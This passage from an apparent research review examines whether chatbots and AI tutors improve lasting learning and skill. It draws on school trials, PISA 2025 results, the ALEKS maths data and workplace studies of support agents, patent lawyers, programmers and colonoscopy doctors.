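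Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly vary how people use the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six. Some told the AI to withhold answers, while others gave students written advice, set them a sequence of prompts or required them to take notes. In four of the six, the intervention raised later unaided scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The other two found no clear gain in what students knew. In one of those, written guidance reduced the number of questions students pasted in but did not improve their exam scores. Pasting may therefore be partly a symptom of something else, such as not caring much about the subject.

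One trial goes against the simplest version of the theory, that early struggle is always good for memory. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam that paid for good results. Some had only the textbook, some could open an AI tutor after a period of reading alone, and some could use the tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. The tutor didn't crowd out reading, so perhaps the students with unrestricted access put in the effort anyway and got help when they were stuck. Restricting access is only useful if students would otherwise use the tutor to avoid the work.

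### Ten years of maths problems

Trials last hours or weeks, and researchers watch the students closely. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens without researchers watching, using 3.2 million records of students working on problems in ALEKS between 2015 and 2025. More than four million students use ALEKS, an online maths platform, each year.

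The records don't show who used a chatbot, so the researchers compared two kinds of problem. A word problem, such as one about two trains or a mixture of acids, is plain text that a student can paste into ChatGPT in seconds. A graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move things around on the screen. Anything that affected all of a student's maths work, such as a new curriculum or a change to the platform, should affect both kinds. If students were using chatbots to solve the problems, the time they spent on word problems should start to fall relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

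After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 2.8 percent a quarter relative to graph problems, or 26.9 percent over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3 percent among high school students and 9 percent among middle school students. There was no detectable change among 10- and 11-year-olds, who have less freedom to use a chatbot for homework. Before ChatGPT, older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems.

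A college student who spends 26.9 percent less time on a problem learns as much if she learns 37 percent more per minute, since 0.731 × 1.37 is about 1. To find out whether students had done this, the researchers looked at a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which maths course a new student can take. Students usually take it once at home, practise on the platform, and take it again. Only some colleges supervise the test in person. The researchers used only the one question in 30, about one per test, that the platform chooses regardless of how well the student is doing, because it is a fairer measure of what students remember.

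On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, but on unsupervised tests they rose by 85 percent.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 25 percent fall in the odds is not a 25 percent fall in right answers. The table applies the estimates to an invented group of students who used to get 60 percent of word problems right, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5.

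| | Odds multiplied by | Odds | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | | 1.50 | 60% |
| Supervised, best estimate | 0.75 | 1.13 | 53% |
| Supervised, worst case in the margin of error | 0.56 | 0.84 | 46% |
| Supervised, mildest case in the margin of error | 0.98 | 1.47 | just under 60% |
| Unsupervised, best estimate | 1.85 | 2.78 | 74% |

The supervised result comes from only 6,698 answers, so its margin of error is wide. The true fall could be a serious one, at about 14 percentage points, or too small to notice.

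The gap between the supervised and unsupervised results matters most for anyone trying to track learning. A college that tested its students only at home would have seen success on word problems rise after 2022 and could have reported that its students were getting better at maths, even though it was using test scores rather than a count of users or logins. A test score is evidence of what a student can do only if somebody knows that the student, not a chatbot, produced it. The same is true of learning poverty and learning-adjusted years of schooling (LAYS), because both use test results.

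Cheating on the unsupervised test is the obvious explanation for the 85 percent rise. Response times support it, since they fell for word problems on unsupervised tests but did not change on supervised ones. The cause of the fall in supervised scores is less certain. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that students learned less because chatbots had been doing their practice, and that no other single cause predicts both results. But the results could have separate causes. For example, declining reading skills could have made word problems harder relative to graph problems, even for students who never used AI, while other students cheated at home. The supervised test records begin only in 2020, so they show little about the trend before ChatGPT.

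The study also can't link a student's practice to their test results, because the data on study time and test results come from different groups of students. Nobody recorded whether any of these students used AI, and asking them might not have produced reliable answers. In an earlier study of 70 undergraduates by Rismanchian and colleagues, more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it. Four of the five researchers on the ALEKS study work for McGraw Hill, which owns and sells the platform.

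Rismanchian told FutureEd that he worries the same thing is happening in writing and science. That is plausible, because a student can paste an essay question into a chatbot as easily as a word problem, but the ALEKS data cover only maths.

### What PISA 2025 can show

The newest international results come from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, which over 760,000 pupils took in 2025. Scores fell in reading, maths and science, Schwartz (2026) reported in *3 Takeaways From the Latest PISA Test of Reading, Math, and Science* when the results came out on 8 September. It was the first PISA since chatbots became common, and many people connected the decline with them. Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, lists excessive use of AI among the causes in *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance* (2026), along with shorter attention spans and a shortage of teachers.

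PISA is well suited to detecting changes in what pupils can do unaided, because they sit it under supervision, without a chatbot, and the OECD has repeated it for more than two decades. AI is much less likely to have inflated these scores than those from ALEKS's unsupervised tests. If chatbots had made the average 15-year-old much better at science, the improvement should have shown up in PISA scores, unless something else was pulling them down.

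A trend can't show why scores changed, though. Scores had already dropped sharply in the 2022 round, before ChatGPT could have had much effect on anyone's schooling. There are also many other possible causes. AsiaOne's *Families' interest in their kids' education is falling around the globe* (2026) reports that parents in many high-income countries are taking less interest in their children's schooling. Schleicher, the OECD's head of PISA, discusses the loss of deep reading as well as AI in his foreword to the results, *La IA no sustituye el pensamiento, lo pone a prueba* (2026).

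PISA also asked pupils about their use of chatbots. El Mostrador's *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026) reports that most pupils use them for schoolwork and that daily users score lower in science, but also that the OECD warns against reading this as cause and effect. For example, suppose chatbots have no effect on scores, and a school has 50 pupils who score 550 in science and 50 who score 450. If 10 of the stronger pupils and 30 of the weaker ones use a chatbot every day, the daily users will average 475 and everyone else 517. The 42-point gap would come entirely from which pupils chose to use the chatbot every day.

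Hong (2026), in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, reports that pupils who use AI once or twice a week score about the same as pupils who don't use it. This could mean that moderate use is harmless, or that moderate users are better organised than other pupils and would have scored higher without AI. Hong also warns of a negative feedback loop among pupils who use AI almost every day. If there is one, low scores are both a cause and a result of heavy use, and a survey that asks each pupil once can't separate the two effects.

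## Do purpose-built AI tutors produce learning that lasts?

A purpose-built AI tutor is an AI system designed or instructed to teach, for example by giving hints instead of answers. In the Turkish maths trial, pupils who used one, GPT Tutor, did far better than their classmates in practice and about the same in the exam. With several other AI tutors, students did better, often scoring around 0.2 standard deviations (SD) higher than a control group on an unaided test straight afterwards. Very few researchers tested students again later. One very large trial that did found a small gain after a week, which could be due to chance.

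### A class, a human tutor or a search engine

Some trials compare AI with pupils' own revision, as *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) does for a science platform called Medly.

Kestin and colleagues tested an AI tutor that students in a Harvard physics course used at home. They chose a harder comparison, an active-learning class where students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. The AI group learned more in less time and reported more engagement and motivation, according to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*. But Harvard students are unusually well prepared and used to studying alone, so the result may not carry over to a class of 13-year-olds.

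*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial comparing human tutors with LearnLM, a model Google had trained further for teaching. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 who were using the maths platform Eedi at five UK secondary schools. When pupils got the first question on a topic wrong, some saw a written hint and others entered a text chat. The trial randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, whose messages a human tutor checked before the pupil saw them.

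| Share of pupils answering correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question on that topic after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Chatting with either kind of tutor helped pupils a great deal with the question they had just got wrong, but they could answer it by remembering the explanation. The first question on the next topic is a better test of learning. On that question, human tutors' advantage over a written hint fell from 26 percentage points to 4.5. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points, with a margin of error running from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The LearnLM team puts the probability that LearnLM was better at about 94 percent.

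LearnLM achieved this under the supervision of 17 human tutors, who approved 76 percent of its messages with almost no changes and edited or rewrote the rest. About 44 percent of their edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after a pupil had lost patience. Without supervision, some of those pupils might have stopped engaging. The study's design also rules out a longer-term comparison, because the same pupil could chat with LearnLM on Monday and a person on Thursday, and an end-of-term exam could not separate their effects.

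AI can also help human tutors. Stanford University's SCALE Initiative *Research Notes* describe a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to tutors as they chat with pupils. Among 1,000 primary school pupils, those whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was up to 9 points for pupils whose tutors had lower ratings or less experience.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) compares study mode, a setting that makes ChatGPT guide students with questions and checks, with Google Search and YouTube. It reports early results from over 300 college students, who had study sessions of about 40 minutes before each of two exams. In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored roughly 15 percent higher than the control group. In neuroscience they also scored higher, but the difference was too small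 to rule out chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

A 15 percent rise is hard to compare with results from other trials. It could mean a move from 40 to 46 or from 80 to 92, and converting it into standard deviations requires knowing how spread out the scores were. OpenAI makes the product it is studying, and its analysis is still under way. It acknowledges that a short study like this can't show whether gains last, and it is now helping to study nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months.

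### Six weeks after school in Nigeria

In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested a longer programme for the World Bank. Pupils aged about 15 in nine state schools in Benin City spent 90 minutes in a computer lab after school twice a week for six weeks. They worked on English in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Copilot is a general chatbot, but teachers supplied opening prompts that told it to act as a tutor. Teachers also walked around to keep pupils on task. The control group had only its normal lessons.

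At the end of the programme, all pupils took a paper test without AI. Pupils who had won a place scored 0.24 SD higher in English, the main outcome, than those who had not. The headline figure of 0.31 SD is for the whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills. More impressively, pupils who had won a place also scored 0.21 SD higher on their schools' own end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the programme had taught. The researchers didn't write that exam, so they can't have fitted it to their lessons.

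The trial doesn't show how much of this gain came from AI. The programme offered 18 extra hours of English, and pupils attended 72 percent of the sessions on average, or about 13 hours. A teacher with a textbook might have achieved some of the same gain in that time. This matters much more to a ministry deciding whether to spend its money on chatbots or extra classes than to one deciding whether to copy the whole programme.

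The result also has two weaknesses. One school supplied a third of the pupils, and leaving it out cuts the gain on the whole test from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. Only 64 percent of the programme group and 50 percent of the control group took the final test, although the gain stays positive under pessimistic assumptions about the missing pupils.

De Simone and colleagues report that the gains equal 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. The gains look that large partly because pupils there seem to learn so little in an ordinary year. The researchers also estimate that each session adds about 0.031 SD and that the gains don't tail off, so 72 sessions over a full school year would add 2.2 SD. This is almost certainly too optimistic, given that Contractor and Reyes cite an average gain of 0.29 SD from structured tutoring by humans.

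Evidence from maths also suggests that returns diminish. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA*, pooled 37 studies of generative AI in maths and found that the gain rises by about 0.14 SD each time the hours double. Going from six weeks to 36 is about 2.6 doublings, which would add roughly 0.36 SD and bring the Nigerian programme to about 0.7 SD after a year. This estimate is rough because it relies on comparing different studies, but 0.7 SD would still be a very large gain.

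### What pupils in Tennessee remembered a week later

The Nigerian control group got nothing extra, so the trial measured the combined effect of AI and more study. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. In March 2026, more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, spent one maths lesson on a practice platform called NUMI. All had the same videos, exercises and worked solutions, and half, chosen by lottery, also had an AI tutor. The tutor offered a hint for the first step and led pupils through the problem after a mistake, but avoided giving direct answers.

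A separate lottery decided whether pupils had to follow a "mastery" rule that let them move on only after getting three questions in a row right. The researchers expected this rule to make the AI tutor more useful, because pupils who can't skip a hard question have more reason to ask for help with it, and pupils who copy one answer still have to solve the next question.

About a week later, pupils took a four-question test without help. Two questions came from the topic they had practised and two from a topic that other pupils had practised instead. Scores on the unpractised topic show roughly what pupils would have known without the lesson.

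Among pupils without AI, the mastery rule added 4.6 questions to the first exercise and raised the share who got three in a row right by 28.7 percentage points. But on a test a week later, these pupils did no better than pupils who had been free to move on. A school that tracked "topics mastered" on a dashboard would have seen a large improvement that did not show up on the test.

The AI tutor made pupils slower but more accurate. Under the mastery rule, pupils with the tutor completed about three fewer questions in the first exercise than pupils without it. After a mistake, pupils with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right, and they needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer, although it took them almost three minutes longer.

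On the delayed test, 40.2 percent of pupils who used the AI tutor under the mastery rule correctly answered the question from the first exercise they practised, compared with 37 percent of pupils without AI. If the tutor made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 6 or 7 times in 100. The researchers looked at several outcomes, which makes a chance result somewhat more likely. The two groups scored almost the same on the matching question from the unpractised topic, as we would expect if the tutor had taught pupils something specific. Without the mastery rule, AI made almost no difference to delayed scores.

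Three percentage points is a small gain, and most pupils in both groups still got the question wrong. But the practice lesson itself also had little effect. Pupils with neither AI nor the mastery rule did only 4.3 points better on the first exercise they had practised than on the one they hadn't, so by this measure the AI tutor added nearly as much as the lesson did.

Results for the second exercise are harder to interpret because slower pupils had less time for it or never reached it. Oreopoulos and colleagues also had a slow website early in the week, which would have hurt the AI group more because its pupils exchanged more messages with the platform. One 50-minute lesson may be too short to show what a good tutor can do.

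The trial is still evidence against judging a tutor by how much work pupils get through. The AI group finished fewer questions and seems to have remembered at least as much. A company that tested the software with and without the tutor and kept the version on which pupils completed more exercises would have removed the tutor.

### Should students have to try first?

Teachers often advise students to try the work themselves before asking AI. Before their experiment, Fischer and colleagues wrote down a prediction that this advice would hold. In their trial, introduced in the previous section, students in Berlin studied a few pages of an economics textbook for 25 minutes with an AI tutor, without one, or with one that appeared only after 10 minutes of reading alone. They then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor.

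Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than the group with only the text. Students who had to wait scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The two tutor groups differed by 0.21 SD. Chance would produce a difference that large about 7 times in 100, so this result is about as uncertain as the Tennessee one.

The chat logs contain a possible reason. Students who had the tutor throughout began by reading and asked it more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of long messages as soon as it appeared, then fewer and fewer. Fischer and colleagues think the delay interrupted students' reading and encouraged them to rely on the tutor all at once. A simpler explanation is that students who had the tutor throughout could get an answer to a question in the fourth minute right away, instead of waiting six minutes.

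This experiment lacked the main temptation of homework, which is to have the tutor do it. Students had nothing to hand in and could earn money only by knowing the material. The researchers also blocked other websites and kept everybody at their desks for the full 25 minutes. Pupils working at home usually don't have these conditions. Even in the laboratory, the gains were concentrated among students who knew less at the start and who reported that they seldom procrastinate.

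The results from Berlin and Tennessee are compatible, because the mastery rule gave pupils a reason to want help, while the 10-minute wait withheld help from students who may already have wanted it. Neither is strong enough to settle how a school should set up a tutor. The Berlin test also came straight after studying, so it can't show whether the advantage would have lasted.

### Fourteen trials side by side

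Contractor and Reyes collected 14 randomised experiments to compare with their own. They accepted only trials that tested students without AI, had a control group with no AI and included at least 50 students. They left out the Harvard and Eedi trials because the control groups there had active teaching or tutoring. The selection is strict, since the SCALE Initiative's *Impact* (2026) page lists 172 randomised trials of AI. The 14 trials mix general chatbots with AI tutors, and their average effect is 0.19 SD, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29.

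| Subject and place | Students | Time with AI | Effect on unaided test (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Sierra Leone | 1,423 | 8 weeks | +0.26 |
| Maths, Turkey | 839 | 4 lessons | −0.19 chatbot, −0.01 tutor |
| English, Nigeria | 759 | 6 weeks | +0.24, and +0.21 on the school exam |
| Esperanto, UK | 572 | 1 session | +0.04, or −0.12 with advice on using AI |
| Physics, China | 349 | 5 weeks | +0.03 to +0.21 |
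| Economics, Germany | 334 | 25 minutes or less | +0.34 unrestricted, +0.13 restricted |
| Programming, Germany | 275 | 90 minutes | −0.01 chatbot, −0.07 tutor |
| Dentistry, China | 187 | 1 week | +0.67 |
| Programming, Germany | 176 | Laboratory practice | +0.25 and +0.42 in two experiments |
| Orthopaedics, China | 110 | 1 week | +0.40 |
| Construction engineering | 95 | Revision | +0.09, or +0.86 with structured prompts |
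| Children's heart medicine, China | 77 | 2 weeks | −0.07 |
| Dentistry, Cyprus | 70 | 1 assignment | +0.52 |
| Programming, ages 10 to 17 | 69 | 10 sessions | −0.05, and +0.41 a week later |

The effects differ most noticeably by trial size. They range from −0.19 to +0.26 SD in the four trials with more than 500 students, and from −0.07 to +0.86 SD in the seven with fewer than 200. Chance affects the results of small trials more, and journals are more likely to publish a small trial when its result is large, so the average effect of 0.19 SD may be somewhat too high.

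Students gained in all three trials where they used AI for five to eight weeks, though the gain in physics was small. Teachers ran the sessions in the Nigerian and Sierra Leonean trials. The Sierra Leone trial used Guided Learning, a teaching mode in Google's Gemini, in half of the weekly maths lessons in some classrooms, and compared those classrooms with others that carried on as usual. Students may have gained in the longer trials because they had more time with the AI, because a teacher was in the room, or both.

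Telling an AI to teach doesn't reliably make it better than an ordinary chatbot. One of the two German programming trials, with 275 students, compared a tutor built for the course with plain ChatGPT. Both groups learned about as much as students with no AI.

Only one of the 14 trials is listed as testing learners a week or more after practice. It had 69 young programmers, who did no better than the control group straight away but somewhat better a week later. The delayed gain may be real, but with so few learners it could easily be due to chance.

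Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, report widely different average effects. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled 10 studies of programming and found an effect of 0.14 SD, with a margin of error that includes zero. Strohmaier and colleagues, who update their analysis every two months, found 0.52 SD for maths in the sixth version (November 2026). *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises a meta-analysis of 69 studies, which reported 0.7 SD for "academic performance", for not separating how well students do with AI from how much they learn.

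Part of the disagreement comes from whether students still had AI during the final test. The programming meta-analysis found this critical to interpreting its average. Averaging results from tests taken with and without AI mixes assisted gains with learning.

In the maths analysis, 17 of the 37 studies did not assign students at random. The 12 studies that randomised individual students had an average effect of 0.35 SD, though Strohmaier and colleagues could not show that study design explains the difference. They removed one study from the latest version because it had reused another group's data without disclosure. In April 2026, a journal retracted one of the most cited meta-analyses of ChatGPT and learning over discrepancies in its analysis.

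In the maths studies, the average effect was 0.68 SD when AI supplemented a teacher and 0.09 SD when it replaced one. The control group in the replacement studies had a teacher, so an effect near zero means that pupils taught by AI alone learned about as much as pupils taught by a person. That would be remarkable if it held up, but it rests on only four studies, and the true effect could be anywhere from a substantial loss to a substantial gain.

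Only 3 of the 37 maths studies included a delayed test. Their average effect was 0.72 SD, so there is no sign that gains vanish, but three studies are too few to be sure. Strohmaier and colleagues found somewhat larger effects for 2025 AI models than for 2024 ones, but the evidence that newer models teach better was inconclusive.

### From 100,000 accounts to pupils who gain

Trials measure the effects of AI tutors when researchers and teachers make sure that students turn up. A government that only gives out accounts may see much smaller effects, because take-up can fall at several points. In Nigeria, schools invited every first-year senior pupil, and 52 percent signed up. Those who won a place attended 72 percent of sessions on average.

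Pupils working on their own may use educational software far less. People in the field call this the "5 percent problem", because for some programs only about 5 percent of pupils reach the amount of use the makers recommend. A company that reports gains only for that 5 percent leaves out nearly everybody who has an account.

If keen users of an AI tutor do better than other pupils, the gap may also come from differences between the pupils themselves. In Nigeria, pupils with better earlier exam results attended more sessions, so comparing keen users with everyone else would have introduced selection bias.

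Take-up may be a particular problem for AI tutors because they don't do what many pupils want. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Turkish pupils with GPT Tutor may have lost interest once they realised it wouldn't give them answers. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which students' interest in practising a language with a chatbot dropped sharply after the first try, although chatbots were much cruder then. NUMI avoided the problem by starting its walkthroughs automatically after mistakes. Only about 42 percent of pupils with the AI tutor and the mastery rule typed a substantive message of their own about maths.

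Suppose a ministry gives 100,000 pupils an account with an AI tutor and wants to know how many will gain. An average effect doesn't reveal how many individual pupils improved, but we can estimate how many more will pass a test:

**Extra passes = accounts × take-up × rise in the pass rate among those who take part**

If half of all pupils would pass without AI and scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.24 SD, as in Nigeria, would raise the pass rate from 50 to about 59.5 percent. A gain of 0.26 SD, as in Sierra Leone, would raise it to about 60.3 percent. The table compares three ways of using the same accounts, assuming that pupils who don't take part gain nothing.

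| How pupils use the accounts | Pupils taking part | Gain among them | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In lessons, with a teacher | 100,000 | 0.26 SD | 10,300 |
| After school, for those who sign up | 52,000 | 0.24 SD | 4,900 |
| At home, with 5 percent using it as intended | 5,000 | 0.24 SD | 470 |

The ministry could truthfully announce 100,000 accounts in all three cases. The last row is probably generous because it assumes that pupils at home gain as much as pupils in a supervised computer lab. The Nigerian gain already reflects missed sessions, so multiplying it by the 72 percent attendance rate would count those absences twice.

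The number of extra passes also depends on the pass mark. If only 10 percent of pupils would pass without AI, as in some countries where few children reach minimum proficiency in reading, a gain of 0.24 SD would raise the pass rate to about 15 percent. The after-school programme would then produce about 2,500 extra passes instead of 4,900.

These figures are all for a test taken soon after the programme ends. At Middlebury College, the gain from AI shrank by a quarter within a week. If the Nigerian gain shrank by the same proportion, the after-school programme's 4,900 extra passes would fall to about 3,700.

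## Do workers who use AI become more skilled?

Most trials of AI at work measure output while workers have the tool. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises several, including three field experiments in which 4,867 software developers completed 26 percent more tasks on average with an AI coding assistant. Only a few studies have gone on to test workers without AI. Some of these found gains, some found losses, and the best-designed one found gains only for experienced workers.

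### Customer support when the assistant was down

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. During each chat, the assistant suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. New and weaker agents gained 30 to 34 percent, while the most experienced gained little.

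The assistant sometimes failed, which let the researchers see how agents worked without it. During these outages, agents who had been using it still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement was larger for those who had used it longer and followed its suggestions more closely. A likely reason is that its developers had trained it on the company's own chats, including those of the best agents, so a newcomer saw dozens of examples a day of how a skilled colleague might reply.

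This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Outages are short, and new agents get faster with practice anyway, so the result depends on estimating how much they would have improved without the assistant. Agents who follow suggestions closely may also be more motivated, and faster chats aren't always better. Contractor and Reyes describe the study cautiously, as "evidence consistent with learning".

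### A business problem in Argentina

In late 2025, Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. Participants had to read a short report, work out the cause and reply with a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Everyone then answered questions without AI about the same business, starting with what had caused the problem.

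The table shows how far people who had been offered AI were ahead of people who had not, in standard deviations (SD). The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of a degree.

| | Less educated | More educated |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the boss, with AI | +1.24 | +0.83 |
| Questions straight afterwards, no AI | +0.17 | +0.07 (no clear difference) |

Less educated people kept only about a seventh of the improvement they showed with AI. While people had AI, it closed three-quarters of the gap between the two education groups. On the unaided questions, the gap was 0.30 SD among people who had never had AI and 0.20 SD among those who had, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

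Even the 0.17 may not be a gain in skill. If the assistant tells a participant that the café is losing customers because its service is slow, she can repeat that when the boss asks for the cause a minute later, but she may be no better at working out what is wrong with the next café. The gain came entirely from the question about the cause, and people who had used AI did no better on the multiple-choice questions. Cruces and colleagues call the effect "carry over" rather than learning, because they tested people immediately and didn't set them a new problem.

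The researchers also looked at how much help people asked for and how long they spent on the task. Among those who asked for a lot of help, people who worked quickly and people who took their time wrote equally good replies, but the slower group scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher on the unaided questions. People who took their time and asked for little help also did well. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for education, age and work experience, but these don't measure conscientiousness, and conscientious people might have remembered more with or without AI.

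### Three months with patent lawyers

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed people doing their normal jobs for much longer. The study randomly assigned 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms to work with an AI drafting tool (90 lawyers) or without one (43). The tool, InFlow, was an unreleased Google product. It could rewrite a passage, add text, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum.

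The lawyers drafted part of a patent for a fictional invention after about 10 days and again after about 90. The AI group used InFlow both times. The second time, all the lawyers also reviewed a badly flawed draft without AI, marking corrections and writing comments. Patent lawyers review each other's drafts this way, looking for mistakes such as calling a feature "essential", which can needlessly narrow what a patent protects. Two lawyers from another firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI.

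| Effect of having AI (SD) | All | Seven or more years' experience | Under seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, with AI | +0.34 | smaller gain | larger gain |
| Second draft, with AI | +0.38 | smaller gain | larger gain |
| Review, no AI | +0.32 | +0.45 | no average gain |
| Lawyers who did the review | 91 | 67 | 24 |

The review's overall figure comes from a newsletter, The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). Junior lawyers gained the most while they had InFlow but, on average, gained nothing when they worked without it. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* explains that their unaided scores also varied more than those of juniors in the control group, with more strong and more weak results. Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that AI was "a performance equalizer, but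 a skill-disequalizer". He thinks only lawyers who already understood the work well could learn from using it.

That is plausible, but the trial is a weak test of it. Only 24 junior lawyers did the review, and 7 of them were in the control group. With groups this small, luck alone would commonly put the averages about 0.45 SD apart, as large as the seniors' whole gain. The trial could easily have missed an improvement among juniors as large as the seniors', or a noticeable decline. Seven people are also too few to show how much junior lawyers' scores would have varied without AI. The seniors' result is firmer, though luck would commonly produce a gap of about 0.26 SD between groups of their size.

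The test may also have suited the seniors, because reviewing a draft is close to the judgement they already exercise without AI, while juniors spend more of their time drafting. At the end of the trial, no one had to write a patent without AI, so the results don't show whether three months with InFlow made juniors better or worse at the task they used it for.

Google ran and funded the trial, six of the seven authors work there, and the firms do patent work for Google. The lottery and the blind grading limit the bias these ties could introduce. Dropout was also similar, with 69 percent of the AI group and 67 percent of the control group completing the review. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, points out that three months is too short to show what happens over a career.

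### Programmers learning something new

Even experienced programmers are beginners when they first use a library, a package of ready-made code with its own rules. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in research published by the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 mostly junior programmers two short tasks that required a Python library they didn't know. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

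The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the control group 67 percent. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter fewer correct answers, though summaries often give it as "17 percent lower". Fan reports the loss as 0.74 standard deviations and notes that the AI group didn't finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors while they worked, so they had practised fixing them.

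Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Three ways of using it went with average quiz scores below 40 percent:

- having it write all the code
- asking a few questions at first, then handing over more and more of the work
- writing code but relying on the assistant to find and fix the errors

Three others went with scores of 65 percent or more, about the same as the control group:

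- having it write the code, then asking questions until they understood it
- asking for code and an explanation together
- asking only about concepts and writing the code themselves

People who asked only about concepts were also faster than everyone except those who handed over all the code, so understanding didn't have to take much time. But each of these groups had two to seven people, and people chose how to work. Someone curious enough to ask how a library works would probably have scored well without an assistant.

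The overall loss is better evidence, because access to AI was assigned at random. But the estimate is imprecise. With about 26 people in each group, the true loss could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the control group would still have been ahead once both groups had used the library for a few weeks.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

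People can also lose a skill they already have. In 2025 *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, at four centres in Poland. The centres introduced an AI system, an image recogniser rather than a chatbot, that marks possible adenomas on the screen during a colonoscopy. According to Scientific American, the doctors had the system on some days and not on others, and all of them had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies before it arrived.

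In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate on days without the AI was 22.4 percent. That is 6 fewer patients in every 100, with a margin of error from about 2 to 10. A missed adenoma can develop into a cancer that the doctor could have prevented, so even a drop of 2 would matter.

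The study compared the same centres before and after they got the AI, with no control group of centres that never got it. Anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to nearly 1,400 in the second, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. Fewer of the patients in the second period may also have had adenomas.

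Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to the AI drawing a box around anything suspicious might search less carefully without it, then recover after a week of working alone. The study has only three months of data after the AI arrived, which isn't enough to distinguish a lapse in attention from a lasting decline. Either would harm patients on days without the AI, but a reminder might fix a lapse, while a lasting decline would call for retraining.

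### Asking workers instead

Asking workers whether AI has made them better would be much cheaper, but their answers can be wrong in both size and direction. In METR's trial, AI slowed programmers down, yet they had predicted that it would make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed that it had sped them up. METR's later data suggested that AI did speed programmers up, but METR considered the data unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

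METR measured speed, and people probably find their own skill harder to judge. Contractor and Reyes asked students who had used AI how much it had changed their test scores, and asked the others how much it would have changed theirs. Students who had used AI were about right, while those who hadn't overestimated its benefit. The general public may underestimate it. In a nationally representative survey in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), most young adults thought that using AI makes people lazier and less capable.

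### What separates gains from losses

Prior expertise doesn't seem to explain the differences between these studies, though the patent trial suggested it might. Workers with less experience or education improved in customer support and in Argentina, but people new to a programming library learned less with AI. Among experts, patent lawyers improved and Polish doctors apparently got worse.

| | Better without AI afterwards | No better, or worse |
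|---|---|---|
| Beginners and less educated people | Support agents, Argentine adults | Junior patent lawyers, programmers with a new library |
| Experts | Senior patent lawyers | Doctors doing colonoscopies |

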